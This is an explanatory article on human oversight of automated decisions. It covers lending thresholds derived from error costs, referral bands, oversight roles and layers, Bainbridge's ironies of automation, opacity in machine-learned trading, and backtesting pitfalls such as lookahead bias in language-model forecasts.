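# Human oversight of automated decisions: what people still have to do, and how it changes their jobs

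## What automation leaves for people to do

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into a decision, or into a recommendation that people normally follow. Lenders use them to grant or refuse loans, trading firms to place orders, retailers to set prices, and courts and public agencies to estimate risks or award benefits. Human oversight is the work of deciding what the system should achieve, checking its decisions, and correcting or halting it when it goes wrong.

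Automation has already gone far in lending. Upstart, an American lending platform, reports that more than 90% of the loans made through it involve no human intervention on its side. This figure excludes applications that did not lead to loans. Across finance more widely, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 54% of firms were testing or using AI models of credit risk, and that 55% named the loss of human oversight among the top risks of AI.

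### A lender before and after

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. It once employed 25 underwriters to judge whether applicants were likely to repay, and each decided 20 applications a day, 20 days a month. An automated system now decides 9,000 of the applications and refers the other 1,000 to the five remaining underwriters. At the old pace, the five could decide 2,000 applications a month, so 1,000 would take half their time. The referrals probably take more, because the cases the system cannot settle tend to be harder.

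About 2% of the system's decisions, or 180 a month, are wrong, meaning that a careful second look at the application would reverse them. This is separate from whether the loan is repaid. One in twenty borrowers with a 95% chance of repaying will default, and those defaults don't make the approvals wrong. A borrower whose income the system misread may also happen to repay. One weakness of this definition is that it uses a careful person's judgment as the standard, when the system may judge some questions better than the person.

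Six tasks remain for the underwriters and for the analysts and managers who work alongside them. Before launch, somebody has to specify what the lender wants from its loans, which data the system may use, and how likely repayment must be for approval. Somebody then tests that specification on past applications, and after that on a limited number of new ones. Once the system is running, people monitor it through totals such as the approval rate and the share of late payments. They also review individual decisions and override some of them, replacing the system's decision with a different one. In rare cases they stop the system and decide applications some other way. Before automation, underwriters did most of these things as part of deciding applications, twenty times a day, and nobody had to organise them as separate jobs.

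### Data, score, threshold, action

The lender's system has four parts. The first is data about the applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. The second is a model, usually a formula that analysts have fitted to past loans, which turns the data into a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. The third is a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one decision to another. The fourth is the action, which may be a payout, a letter of refusal or a referral to a person. A lender that refers cases needs two thresholds. The system approves applicants above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one and refers those in between, so moving the thresholds apart sends more work to people.

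A wrong decision can begin in any of the four parts, and where it begins determines who can correct it. An underwriter can fix a mistyped income in a single file, but if the model scores a whole group of applicants too high, the underwriter can do little more than tell the people who maintain the model.

When the system wrongly approves a loan, it puts the lender's money at risk, and the mistake often shows up later as missed payments. When it wrongly refuses one, the lender loses the interest and the applicant goes without the loan. That mistake usually leaves no trace, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. Lowering the approval threshold produces fewer wrong refusals but more wrong approvals. The 2% error rate counts both kinds together, so the 180 wrong decisions could be 150 approvals and 30 refusals, or the reverse. The lender would need to respond quite differently in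 each case.

### Approving, watching and setting goals

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for the three positions people can take towards an automated system. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, as an underwriter does with a referred application. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions, like a colleague who watches the day's approvals and can hold a payout. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, like a credit manager who sets the thresholds and reads the monthly figures.

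These names are loose, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect without the person, the person is a gate. If the decision takes effect anyway and the person can only prevent or change it, the person is a switch. A small change of procedure can turn one into the other. If a lender pays out only once an underwriter approves, the underwriter is a gate. If it pays out after an hour unless the underwriter objects, the same underwriter is a switch. An inattentive underwriter holds loans up under the first rule and lets them through under the second.

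Requiring a person to approve each decision does not necessarily protect applicants. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is a necessary step in the process but, as Baum and Laux point out, oversees nothing. A well-prepared person who can stop the system, but whose approval is not required, may protect applicants better.

Timing also affects what people can change. Someone who watches live can catch a decision before it takes effect, whereas someone who reads the logs each week can only change later ones. A delayed review can still stop a decision if the system waits for it, as when the lender holds each day's approvals overnight and releases them after a check. People can also set limits in advance, for example by barring the system from approving loans above a certain sum. Baum and Laux count this as involvement in the running system only if people later review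 how the limit has worked and revise it where necessary.

The five underwriters are gates for the 1,000 referrals and, if they also watch the other 9,000, switches for those. Baum and Laux see a tension in such double roles, because people who work inside a process know it well but can lose the distance needed to check it properly. A subtler risk is that after enough years with the scores, an underwriter may come to judge applicants much as the model scores them, and the second opinion is then no longer independent. They give the example of an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow a warning system's predictions. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level and showing front-line staff where their judgment departs from an outside benchmark.

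Firms give some kinds of system more freedom than others, and so far they give little to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 80% of responding firms had deployed agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to a Chinese news article that drew on the Financial Times, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

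### Layers and aims of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) puts these roles into one framework, which grew out of a week-long seminar in Germany in 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) records that seminar. The framework treats oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people, train them and give them the means to act. Those people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention did. The framework measures their success by how much less likely and less severe they make harm, not by how many cases they look at.

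Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers.

| Layer | What people watch | What they can do | At the example lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single decisions, before they do harm | Halt, change or override the decision | An underwriter spots a mistyped income and holds the payout |
| Systemic | Patterns across many decisions | Recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or reorganise the work around it | An analyst sees that scores for self-employed applicants run too high and corrects the model |
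| Compliance | Whether the system meets legal and contractual duties | Enforce those duties | A compliance officer finds that the system uses data it may not use and orders a change |

The boundaries between layers are not always clear. The framework describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but its example is a hospital officer who works from patient reports and then orders retraining, which takes longer. The seminar's discussion of hiring software shows more clearly why layers are needed. There, Langer and colleagues separate individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. A slight bias against one group may not be visible in any single file, so someone has to examine the files together. People also have to pass information between layers. An underwriter who finds the same mistyped income in three applications can correct those files, but the cause may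 be the web form, which someone else has to fix.

Oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that people take charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as the underwriters do with every referral. Error detection means finding inadequate decisions among those the system has already made, such as the 180 among the lender's 9,000. The third aim, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is for people and the system to do better together than either would alone. That requires leaving good decisions alone as well as catching bad ones. If reviewers glanced over all 9,000 decisions, reversed half of the 180 wrong ones and mistakenly reversed 1% of the 8,820 right ones, they would remove 90 errors but add 88.

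Oversight works only if overseers have information that shows the problem, notice it and read it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action they can practicably take at the time. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these conditions, people carry the responsibility for harm they have no power to prevent. The researchers tried their template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise exposed a plan with two official overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. That is useful to find before launch, but the exercises did not measure whether oversight planned this way catches more errors.

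### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the work left to people can be harder than the work that was automated. She wrote mainly about the process industries, where operators had once controlled equipment by hand, and used some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting them. The tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic control and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

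Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators used to maintain through routine work. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around its target. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only been watching may now perform like a novice. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Under manual control, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

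Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but now wants the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgment, which the computer was installed to replace.

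She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The five-page paper draws on other people's experiments and on experience of plants. It gives good reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how much there is.

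### From the control room to the office

Later papers have applied the argument far beyond process plants. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies it to user interface design, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) to supervising AI agents. Not all of the argument fits an office like the lender's.

Bainbridge's points about manual skill and quick reactions apply least to underwriting. Underwriters don't operate physical controls, and a loan application can usually wait a few hours. Bainbridge also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. An underwriter can open an unfamiliar file and find most of what matters in it, whereas a plant operator has to know what the process has been doing.

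She recommended automatic shut-down for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. Office processes meet that condition only in part. If the lender's system shut down, its five underwriters could decide only 100 of the 500 applications that arrive each working day. It is also unclear what a safe stop would be. Langer and colleagues list the meaning of a "safe state" among the open problems for hiring systems, which do not work in real time. Lending has the same problem, because refusing everyone, approving everyone and keeping everyone waiting all do harm.

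The point about fading knowledge does apply here, though Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. The lender's referrals give each underwriter similar practice, at about ten a day, but they are all borderline cases. The underwriters no longer see the plainly good and plainly bad applications they once learned to judge the rest against, and a new recruit will never have seen them. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that expertise does erode in this way, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

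Underwriters also face the impossible task, though in a milder form. They can't recompute in their heads a score that draws on many variables, and if the model predicts repayment better than people do, their hunches about the score are worth little. But they can still add information that the system never had, for example by ringing an employer or noticing that two records belong to different people with the same name.

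Monitoring may be harder in the office than in the plant. The half-hour limit comes from watching a quiet display, so it shouldn't be applied to someone who is actively reading files. The rarity of errors is still a problem, because a reviewer who rechecks 20 of the system's decisions a day will see a wrong one only about every two and a half days. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. In a plant, temperatures and pressures can trip an alarm, but no alarm goes off when the lender's system wrongly refuses someone. The applicant gets the same letter as everyone else the system refused, and may well borrow elsewhere.

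## Writing the decision down: objectives, thresholds and referrals

An underwriter who decides twenty applications a day relies on habit and experience, and never has to state exactly what counts as a bad loan or how many good applicants are worth turning away to avoid one. An automated system needs both in writing before it can decide anything, so somebody has to turn the underwriters' practice into a specification. The example lender's specification could look like this.

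| Part | What underwriters did | What the lender writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Judged whether the applicant was likely to repay | The chance that the borrower falls 90 days behind within two years, which counts as a default |
| Costs | Grew stricter after a run of bad loans | A repaid loan earns 300 and a default loses 2,700 |
| Exclusions | Passed business loans to a colleague | The system scores personal loans only |
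| Limits | Refused people whose debts looked unmanageable | No approval if repayments would exceed 40% of income, whatever the score |
| Referrals | Took longer over odd files | An underwriter decides if the chance of default is between 6% and 14%, or if the file meets a condition on a list |

Costs and limits work differently. A larger possible profit can justify a riskier loan, but no profit justifies an exception to the 40% limit.

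### The outcome to predict

The outcome has to be something the lender can look up for past borrowers. The lender wants profitable loans that leave borrowers no worse off, but its records don't show which loans did that, so it checks whether the borrower fell 90 days behind instead. That measure is fairly close to the goal, though a borrower who keeps up the payments by skipping the rent still counts as a success.

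Past approval would be a worse stand-in, although it is easier to collect. The lender has it at once for every applicant, whereas repayment takes years to observe, and then only for people who got loans. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) used approval to test language models on 20,000 applications to the American platform LendingClub, half accepted and half rejected. That suited a study of whether a model would match a person's decision. But a lender that trained its system on the same target would get one that repeated its old underwriters' decisions. If they had wrongly refused seasonal workers for years, the system would be counted as accurate every time it did the same.

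Stand-ins can also mislead a model's developers, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) documents a case from credit risk. Developers often compare models by how well they rank borrowers, measured as the chance that a random defaulter gets a worse score than a random borrower who repays. A new model gained 0.0143 on this measure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In 6,517 actual decisions, it caught six more defaults than the strongest competing model and declined four fewer good applicants, a difference that could easily be chance. The ranking measure counts every pair of borrowers equally, but a lender gains only when a better score moves someone across the threshold.

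### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be an applicant's chance of default. If the lender approves the loan, it earns 300 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 2,700 with probability *p*. If it refuses, it earns nothing. On average, approving therefore brings in

300 × (1 − *p*) − 2,700 × *p* = 300 − 3,000 × *p*.

This is positive when *p* is below 300/3,000, or 10%. An applicant with an 8% chance of default earns the lender 60 on average, and one with a 12% chance costs it 60. In general, the threshold is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a default. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, states the same rule in terms of the costs of the two errors. Expressed as a chance of repayment, the threshold is 90%.

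Only the ratio matters, so doubling both figures leaves the threshold at 10%. Changing one of them moves it.

| Cost of refusing a good borrower | Cost of a default | Approve below |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,700 | 10% |
| 300 | 5,700 | 5% |
| 300 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 600 | 2,700 | 18.2% |

The costs of the two errors also vary from loan to loan. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a separate threshold for every customer in two public credit datasets because these costs differ so much. A lender that offers loans of several sizes could put the formula in its specification instead of a fixed 10%.

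The formula works only if the scores match actual default rates. If applicants with a score of 8% default 12% of the time, the lender approves them and loses an average of 60 on each. Choosing the threshold carefully can matter more than improving the model. In the credit-risk test, the new model cut the cost of errors by less than 2%, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* concludes that setting the threshold from explicit costs would achieve more than searching further for better models.

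The lender could instead build the costs into the model by weighting a missed default nine times as heavily as a wrong refusal during training. In the textbook case, this leads to the same decisions, but Gans explains why it may not in practice. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model simple, and this pulls scores towards the middle. The model may then give the same score to applicants with an 8% and a 12% risk of default, and no threshold can separate them. Keeping the costs outside the model also lets the lender change them without retraining it.

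Gans's proof depends on a mathematical condition that some common weightings do not meet, and it assumes that whoever uses the probability applies the threshold correctly. People who find probabilities hard to use may do better with a model that has the costs built in. At the lender, software applies the threshold to most applications, so this difficulty matters mainly for the underwriters who read scores on referred files.

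### Choosing the costs

Setting the 300 and the 2,700 is partly accounting, since the lender can average what past loans earned and lost. But these figures leave out harm to the applicant. Someone the lender wrongly refuses may be unable to repair the car that gets them to work. If managers value that harm at 300, the total loss from a wrong refusal becomes 600 and the threshold rises to 18.2%. They might also count the harm that a default does to the borrower, which would lower the threshold again. Managers have to decide whether to count either harm, because they can't work that out from records of past loans.

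Estimates of the relative cost of the two kinds of error differ widely. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites two estimates for auditors, who can miss a company that is about to go bankrupt or wrongly raise the alarm about a solvent one. In one, a miss costs about 35 times as much as a false alarm, and in the other, 10 to 50 times as much. The auditor should raise the alarm when the chance of bankruptcy exceeds about 9% if the ratio is 10, or about 2% if it is 50.

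Managers who cannot name a figure may still be able to rank outcomes, as the same paper suggests. An analyst could ask the lender's managers whether one more default would be worse than five more wrong refusals, and whether it would be worse than ten. If they say it would be worse than five but not as bad as ten, the cost ratio lies between 5 and 10 and the threshold between about 17% and 9%. It also helps to show managers how the threshold changes across a range of cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence, sets out seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which move the threshold from 91% to 10%.

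A less sound shortcut is to infer how bad each outcome would be from the model's own probabilities. Rare outcomes are often the more harmful ones, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) objects that a model learns how likely an outcome is, not how bad it would be.

If nobody states how serious each kind of error is, the system's decisions will still imply a weighting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advised people whether to seek emergency care. In that test, the service caught only about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to hospital. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The model's probabilities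 ranked the cases well, but the service had acted as if needless visits were worse than missed emergencies.

The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The researchers could not rerun the service itself, and the lack of stated weights for the two errors did not fully explain its poor result. They also found that the weights implied by models' recommendations varied between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model, so an organisation that does not state its own weights will get ones that depend on the model it bought.

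### Prediction and judgement

Economists use the term "judgement" for the work of deciding how bad each mistake would be. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates it from prediction, which uses known information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement means working out what each action would be worth in each situation. A bank that knows a payment is fraudulent refuses it. If the bank is unsure, it has to know how bad it would be to let a fraud through and how bad to turn away an honest customer. In the paper's model, machines make prediction easy, while judgement takes people time and effort. Better prediction generally makes judgement more valuable, provided the judgement isn't too difficult.

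People can exercise judgement in advance instead of case by case. The lender's managers do this for thousands of applications when they write down 300 and 2,700. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) point out that judgement fixed beforehand cannot adapt to a situation nobody foresaw. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because the tools also make flexible human judgement more productive.

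The 2019 model assumes that only people can judge. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that this no longer holds, because an AI model that ranks job applications or certifies a compliance report produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost. In Lovén's view, verification and the authority to make others accept a judgement are now scarce. This is an opinion article and does not measure how good the machine's judgements are. The economists have themselves moved partly towards this view, writing in their 2025 paper that generative AI provides aspects of judgement. But in an interview published that August, Agrawal maintained that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*).

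Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, divides the work further, which makes the disagreement easier to settle. Evaluation means assessing a case against a criterion, judgement means deciding which grounds matter, and authorisation means deciding that those grounds are good enough to commit the organisation. Machines may reduce the effort of evaluation to very little without doing the same for judgement or authorisation. More evaluations don't necessarily provide more evidence. Hill cites a test in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

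The triage results support part of each position. The models' recommendations implied costs that nobody had specified, so machines do supply something that works like judgement. But the implied costs differed between models, and a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic could reasonably want different ones. A language model could draft the lender's cost figures, perhaps well, but the managers who answer for the losses and refusals would still have to decide whether to adopt them.

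### Which cases go to a person

A referral is worth paying for only if the underwriter might change the decision. Suppose a lender breaks even on applicants with a 10% chance of default, and an underwriter's enquiries raise or lower the estimated chance by six percentage points, equally often. For an applicant at 3%, even bad news raises the estimate only to 9%, so the lender approves the loan either way and the enquiries are wasted. For an applicant at 10%, bad news raises the estimate to 16%, and the lender refuses. Good news lowers it to 4%, and the loan then earns 180 on average. The two results are equally likely, so the review raises the lender's expected profit from zero to 90.

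That value falls by 15 for each percentage point that the score moves away from 10%. A review costs 30 if an underwriter costs 6,000 a month and handles 200 referrals in that time. At that rate, a review is worth more than it costs for applicants who score between 6% and 14%, which is why the specification uses that band. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) prices human review of online content in the same way, as time multiplied by hourly pay.

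Some published formulas assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two cut-offs on that assumption. With the lender's figures, they would send every applicant with a default risk between about 1% and 90% to an underwriter, because a reviewer who always knew who would default would be worth consulting on almost every file. No underwriter knows that, so to set a sensible band the lender has to estimate how much a review reveals, which it can only do from records of past reviews.

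AI agents that decide when to ask a person need a similar rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an error costs four times as much as a referral, a system should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure of being right. They told eight language models how accurate their predictions were likely to be and recorded when the models asked for help. GPT-5-mini referred half its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick did so at about 92%. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices about referral from 65% to 87%. They also trained a smaller model on worked calculations, and it chose correctly almost every time. When they stopped telling it how accurate it was, it chose correctly about 84% of the time.

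Referring only the cases whose scores fall within a set band will miss those where the model gives a confident score that is wrong because its data lack something. For example, an underwriter may know that the largest employer in a town has announced it will close. The model puts the employees' risk of default at 3% because they have steady pay and clean credit histories. The underwriter knows that 3% is too low, but cannot calculate the correct figure because there are no past cases to base it on.

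To turn this into a referral rule, the lender needs something software can read, in this case the employer's name on the payslip. The system then refers every applicant that employer pays until a set date, when somebody reviews the rule. If the rule catches 60 applications a month, checking them costs 1,800 a month. Preventing two defaults every three months would cover that.

Analysts can collect referral rules by giving underwriters old files with the scores hidden, then asking them about each file where they disagree with the system. An underwriter may point to something in the file, such as pay that always drops in winter, and the analyst can write a rule for it or add it to the model. If the underwriter says a phone call would have settled the matter, the rule has to pick out files where a call is likely to help, such as those with a gap in employment. If nothing in the data marks a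 case, no rule will find it, so staff who deal with applicants also need a way to refer files by hand. A rule only sends a file to an underwriter, so the lender still has to check whether the underwriters' extra knowledge improves the result.

In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues doubt that the most complicated decisions should go to people. They suggest that people are most useful in situations that are too uncommon for anyone to have written a rule, but that a person could judge once the facts were clear. In common situations, someone already knows the best action and can program it. In the rarest ones, nobody may know anything better than a safe default, which a machine can also apply. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as speculation, and it depends on having a default that is safe. A lender could easily program a system to refuse every strange application, but this would be hard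 on the applicants.

### Trading rules that people write and rules that machines find

The lender's model learns its scores from past loans, but people set the threshold, the limits and the referral rules. At trading firms, people have specified both more and less of the decision than this. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* describes two generations of trading systems. In the first, which took off early this century, a trader studied the market and defined a strategy, and programmers turned it into if-then rules. A rule might buy a share when demand suddenly rises and sell it moments later if the price has gone up.

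Since the mid-2010s, more firms have added or switched to systems that find their own strategies through machine learning. Tyler Capital, a trading firm, has worked this way since 2014. People still design the learning system and select and clean its data. The system works out what to buy and sell, when, and how much.

*Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) compared the two approaches through 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading. It found that with certain forms of machine learning, people lacked insight into how and why their systems produced particular trading rules, and that this changed the risks firms face from missing knowledge, particularly when market conditions change dramatically. A trader who wrote a rule about rising demand knows what it relies on and can withdraw it when that no longer holds, whereas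 staff who run a learned strategy may see only that it has begun to lose money. *The Absorption and Multiplication of Uncertainty in Machine-learning-driven Finance* uses the term "critical model uncertainty" for the uncertainty firms take on about their models when they use them to reduce uncertainty about the market.

Interviews can establish what people say they understand, but not whether learned strategies fail more often than written ones. Managers can also lose track of what written rules do. According to ScienceNordic, trading firms often make their teams compete, and managers struggle to keep track of what each team has built, so one firm's algorithms can end up trading against each other. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, recount how the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in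 2012, after its system unexpectedly triggered dormant code. The staff could read each rule but had not foreseen what the rules would do together.

When a written rule is faulty, someone can at least find and correct it afterwards, but even the developers of a deep neural network may be unable to tell why it made a particular trade. Firms can still cap how much such a system may invest, but ScienceNordic points out that the right controls are hard to define when nobody can explain the decisions. The lender can set its 40% limit because underwriters have seen what happens to borrowers who take on too much debt. A trading firm that doesn't know what its strategy depends on has much less evidence for choosing a limit.

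## Backtesting: trying the system on past cases

A backtest applies a decision rule to past cases to see how well the rule would have done. A lender, for example, can test a rule on several years of applications in minutes, without lending money or refusing anyone. But a backtest can easily make a bad system look good, usually because of a choice somebody made when setting it up.

### The procedure

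The lender's analysts first write down the question and the measure of success. They could ask whether the new system, with its 10% threshold, would have earned more per application than the underwriters did. Then they choose a test period. The lender counts defaults over two years, so applications from the last two years are too recent to use. The analysts reserve the most recent usable year for testing and develop the system on the years before it.

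The test period should include bad times as well as good. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested programs that ask a language model which shares to buy and sell. The tests covered the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. If the analysts leave the question the backtest is meant to answer vague at this stage, people end up picking the measure after they have seen the results.

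Next, the analysts rebuild what the lender knew on the day of each application. Databases often overwrite old values, so a file may now show last month's income, or a debt the applicant took on after the decision. Some fields exist only because of the outcome. A column for calls from the collections department, for example, will predict default almost perfectly. The analysts have to work out when the lender learned the value in each field. The usual signs of a mistake are implausibly good results and predictions that depend almost entirely on one field.

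Analysts then add costs, which for the lender include the underwriters' time, at 30 per referral. A trading strategy that gains 0.1% each time it buys and sells a share earns nothing if each of the two trades costs 0.05%. Wang charged 0.05% a trade, plus a tenth of the overnight price change and an amount that grew with the size of the order. Analysts who are unsure of their costs can raise their estimates by half and check whether the strategy is still profitable.

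People running a backtest have to choose the software and the number of runs. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can give materially different results in different backtesting programs. Systems with a random element also need several runs. In Wang's tests, returns from two runs of the same language model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run could easily have put them in the wrong order. Someone else should also be able to repeat a run and get the same figures. Wang replayed all 91 runs of the main study and recovered every recorded trade.

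The analysts then compare the result with a simple rule and with what people decided at the time. The lender's simple rule could be to approve anyone who has missed no payments in the past year and whose repayments would stay under 40% of income. If the model barely beats that rule, the lender is paying for a more complex system that adds little.

In Wang's comparison, no language model averaged a gain of more than 8.1% in 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 12.1% and a textbook rule that follows price trends gained 19.0%. In 2022 the models lost less than the index, but this may not reflect skill, since on average they had only 44% of their money in shares. Wang also compared each run with versions in which each share traded was swapped for a random one from the same industry on the same day. The models' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the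 50th expected without skill. These were small and mid-size models, so stronger ones might do better.

Last, the analysts test the system once on the held-back year. If they adjust the system after a disappointing result and test it again, the held-back applications have become part of its development, and the new result will overstate how well the system performs. A log of every run makes repeated tests easy to spot.

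### News from the future

In trading, the second step goes wrong when somebody matches news to prices by date alone. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good results or a better outlook, and bets against the share after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade. When trades could happen only after a headline came out, at the next morning's price, the rule lost 0.067% a trade.

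The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed at 16:00. Matching by date paired a 16:05 headline with the 16:00 price, so the simulated purchase happened before the news was published. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 1.03% each, but with the correct times they lost 0.083%.

The choice of cases can also bring later information into a test. Wang's tests used 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in each would have gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the index fund, because the list contains companies that stayed large. A lender would make the same mistake if it tested its system only on people who are still its customers.

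Software can check for some leaks. Wang's check replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and replays the test. If anything the system saw up to that day changes, later information has reached it. When the chosen days were ones on which the system made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted. With fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data, so a person still has to decide which days to check.

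### Models that have already read the answers

A backtest of a language model can be misleading even when every input has the right date, because the model's training data may include reports of what happened next. This can affect any case from before the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak. Kodak's share price rose by as much as 318% on the next trading day, and the heavy coverage almost certainly entered the training data of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If that model is now given the headline and predicts a rise, nobody can tell whether it could have done so without that coverage.

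Models remember a good deal about past share prices. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured how much such memory might improve backtest results. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over six months of 2021 and again over the last six months of 2024. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios (return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return) were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. Some of that fall may be unrelated to memory, because two periods with the same overall return can still suit different strategies.

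A cleaner method keeps the test period fixed and changes the text the model is trained on. Researchers have trained separate models on text up to the end of each year, so that a test on 2020 can use a model trained only on earlier text. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared such models with versions that were also trained on later text. The later text raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46, though a third model showed no such pattern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier comparison in which a restricted model had a ratio of 0.95 and two unrestricted ones had ratios of 1.53 and 1.76. On those figures, at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictive ability was genuine. The bias is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task.

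Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not solve the problem. Such instructions did not help in a test Ren and colleagues describe, in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Hiding names and dates helps only partly, because models can work them out from small clues.

Newer models may be more prone to this than older ones. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of American economic data, as published at the time, and asked for market forecasts. All six models from 2026 gave more pessimistic forecasts for crisis months, relative to calm ones, when the data included the date. When Jia put a false date on the same data, the pessimism followed the false date. Jia could measure the effect of including the real date on three models from 2024, and none of them became more pessimistic about crisis months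 relative to calm ones.

Jia also found that models' working knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the cutoff date their makers stated. An analyst who compares results before and after that date will therefore include some months the model knows nothing about in the "before" group, and underestimate the effect of memory. An audit of this kind cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, far less than a misleading backtest could cost a trading firm.

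Some researchers try to remove the effect of a model's memory of past events while it runs. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, did this for eleven models, and the correlation between the models' ranking on old data and their ranking on data from after the training cutoff rose from 0.78 to 0.85. This improves the ranking but doesn't make any one result trustworthy. Testing only on events after the cutoff avoids the problem but leaves little data for a new model, so firms also need trials on live cases.

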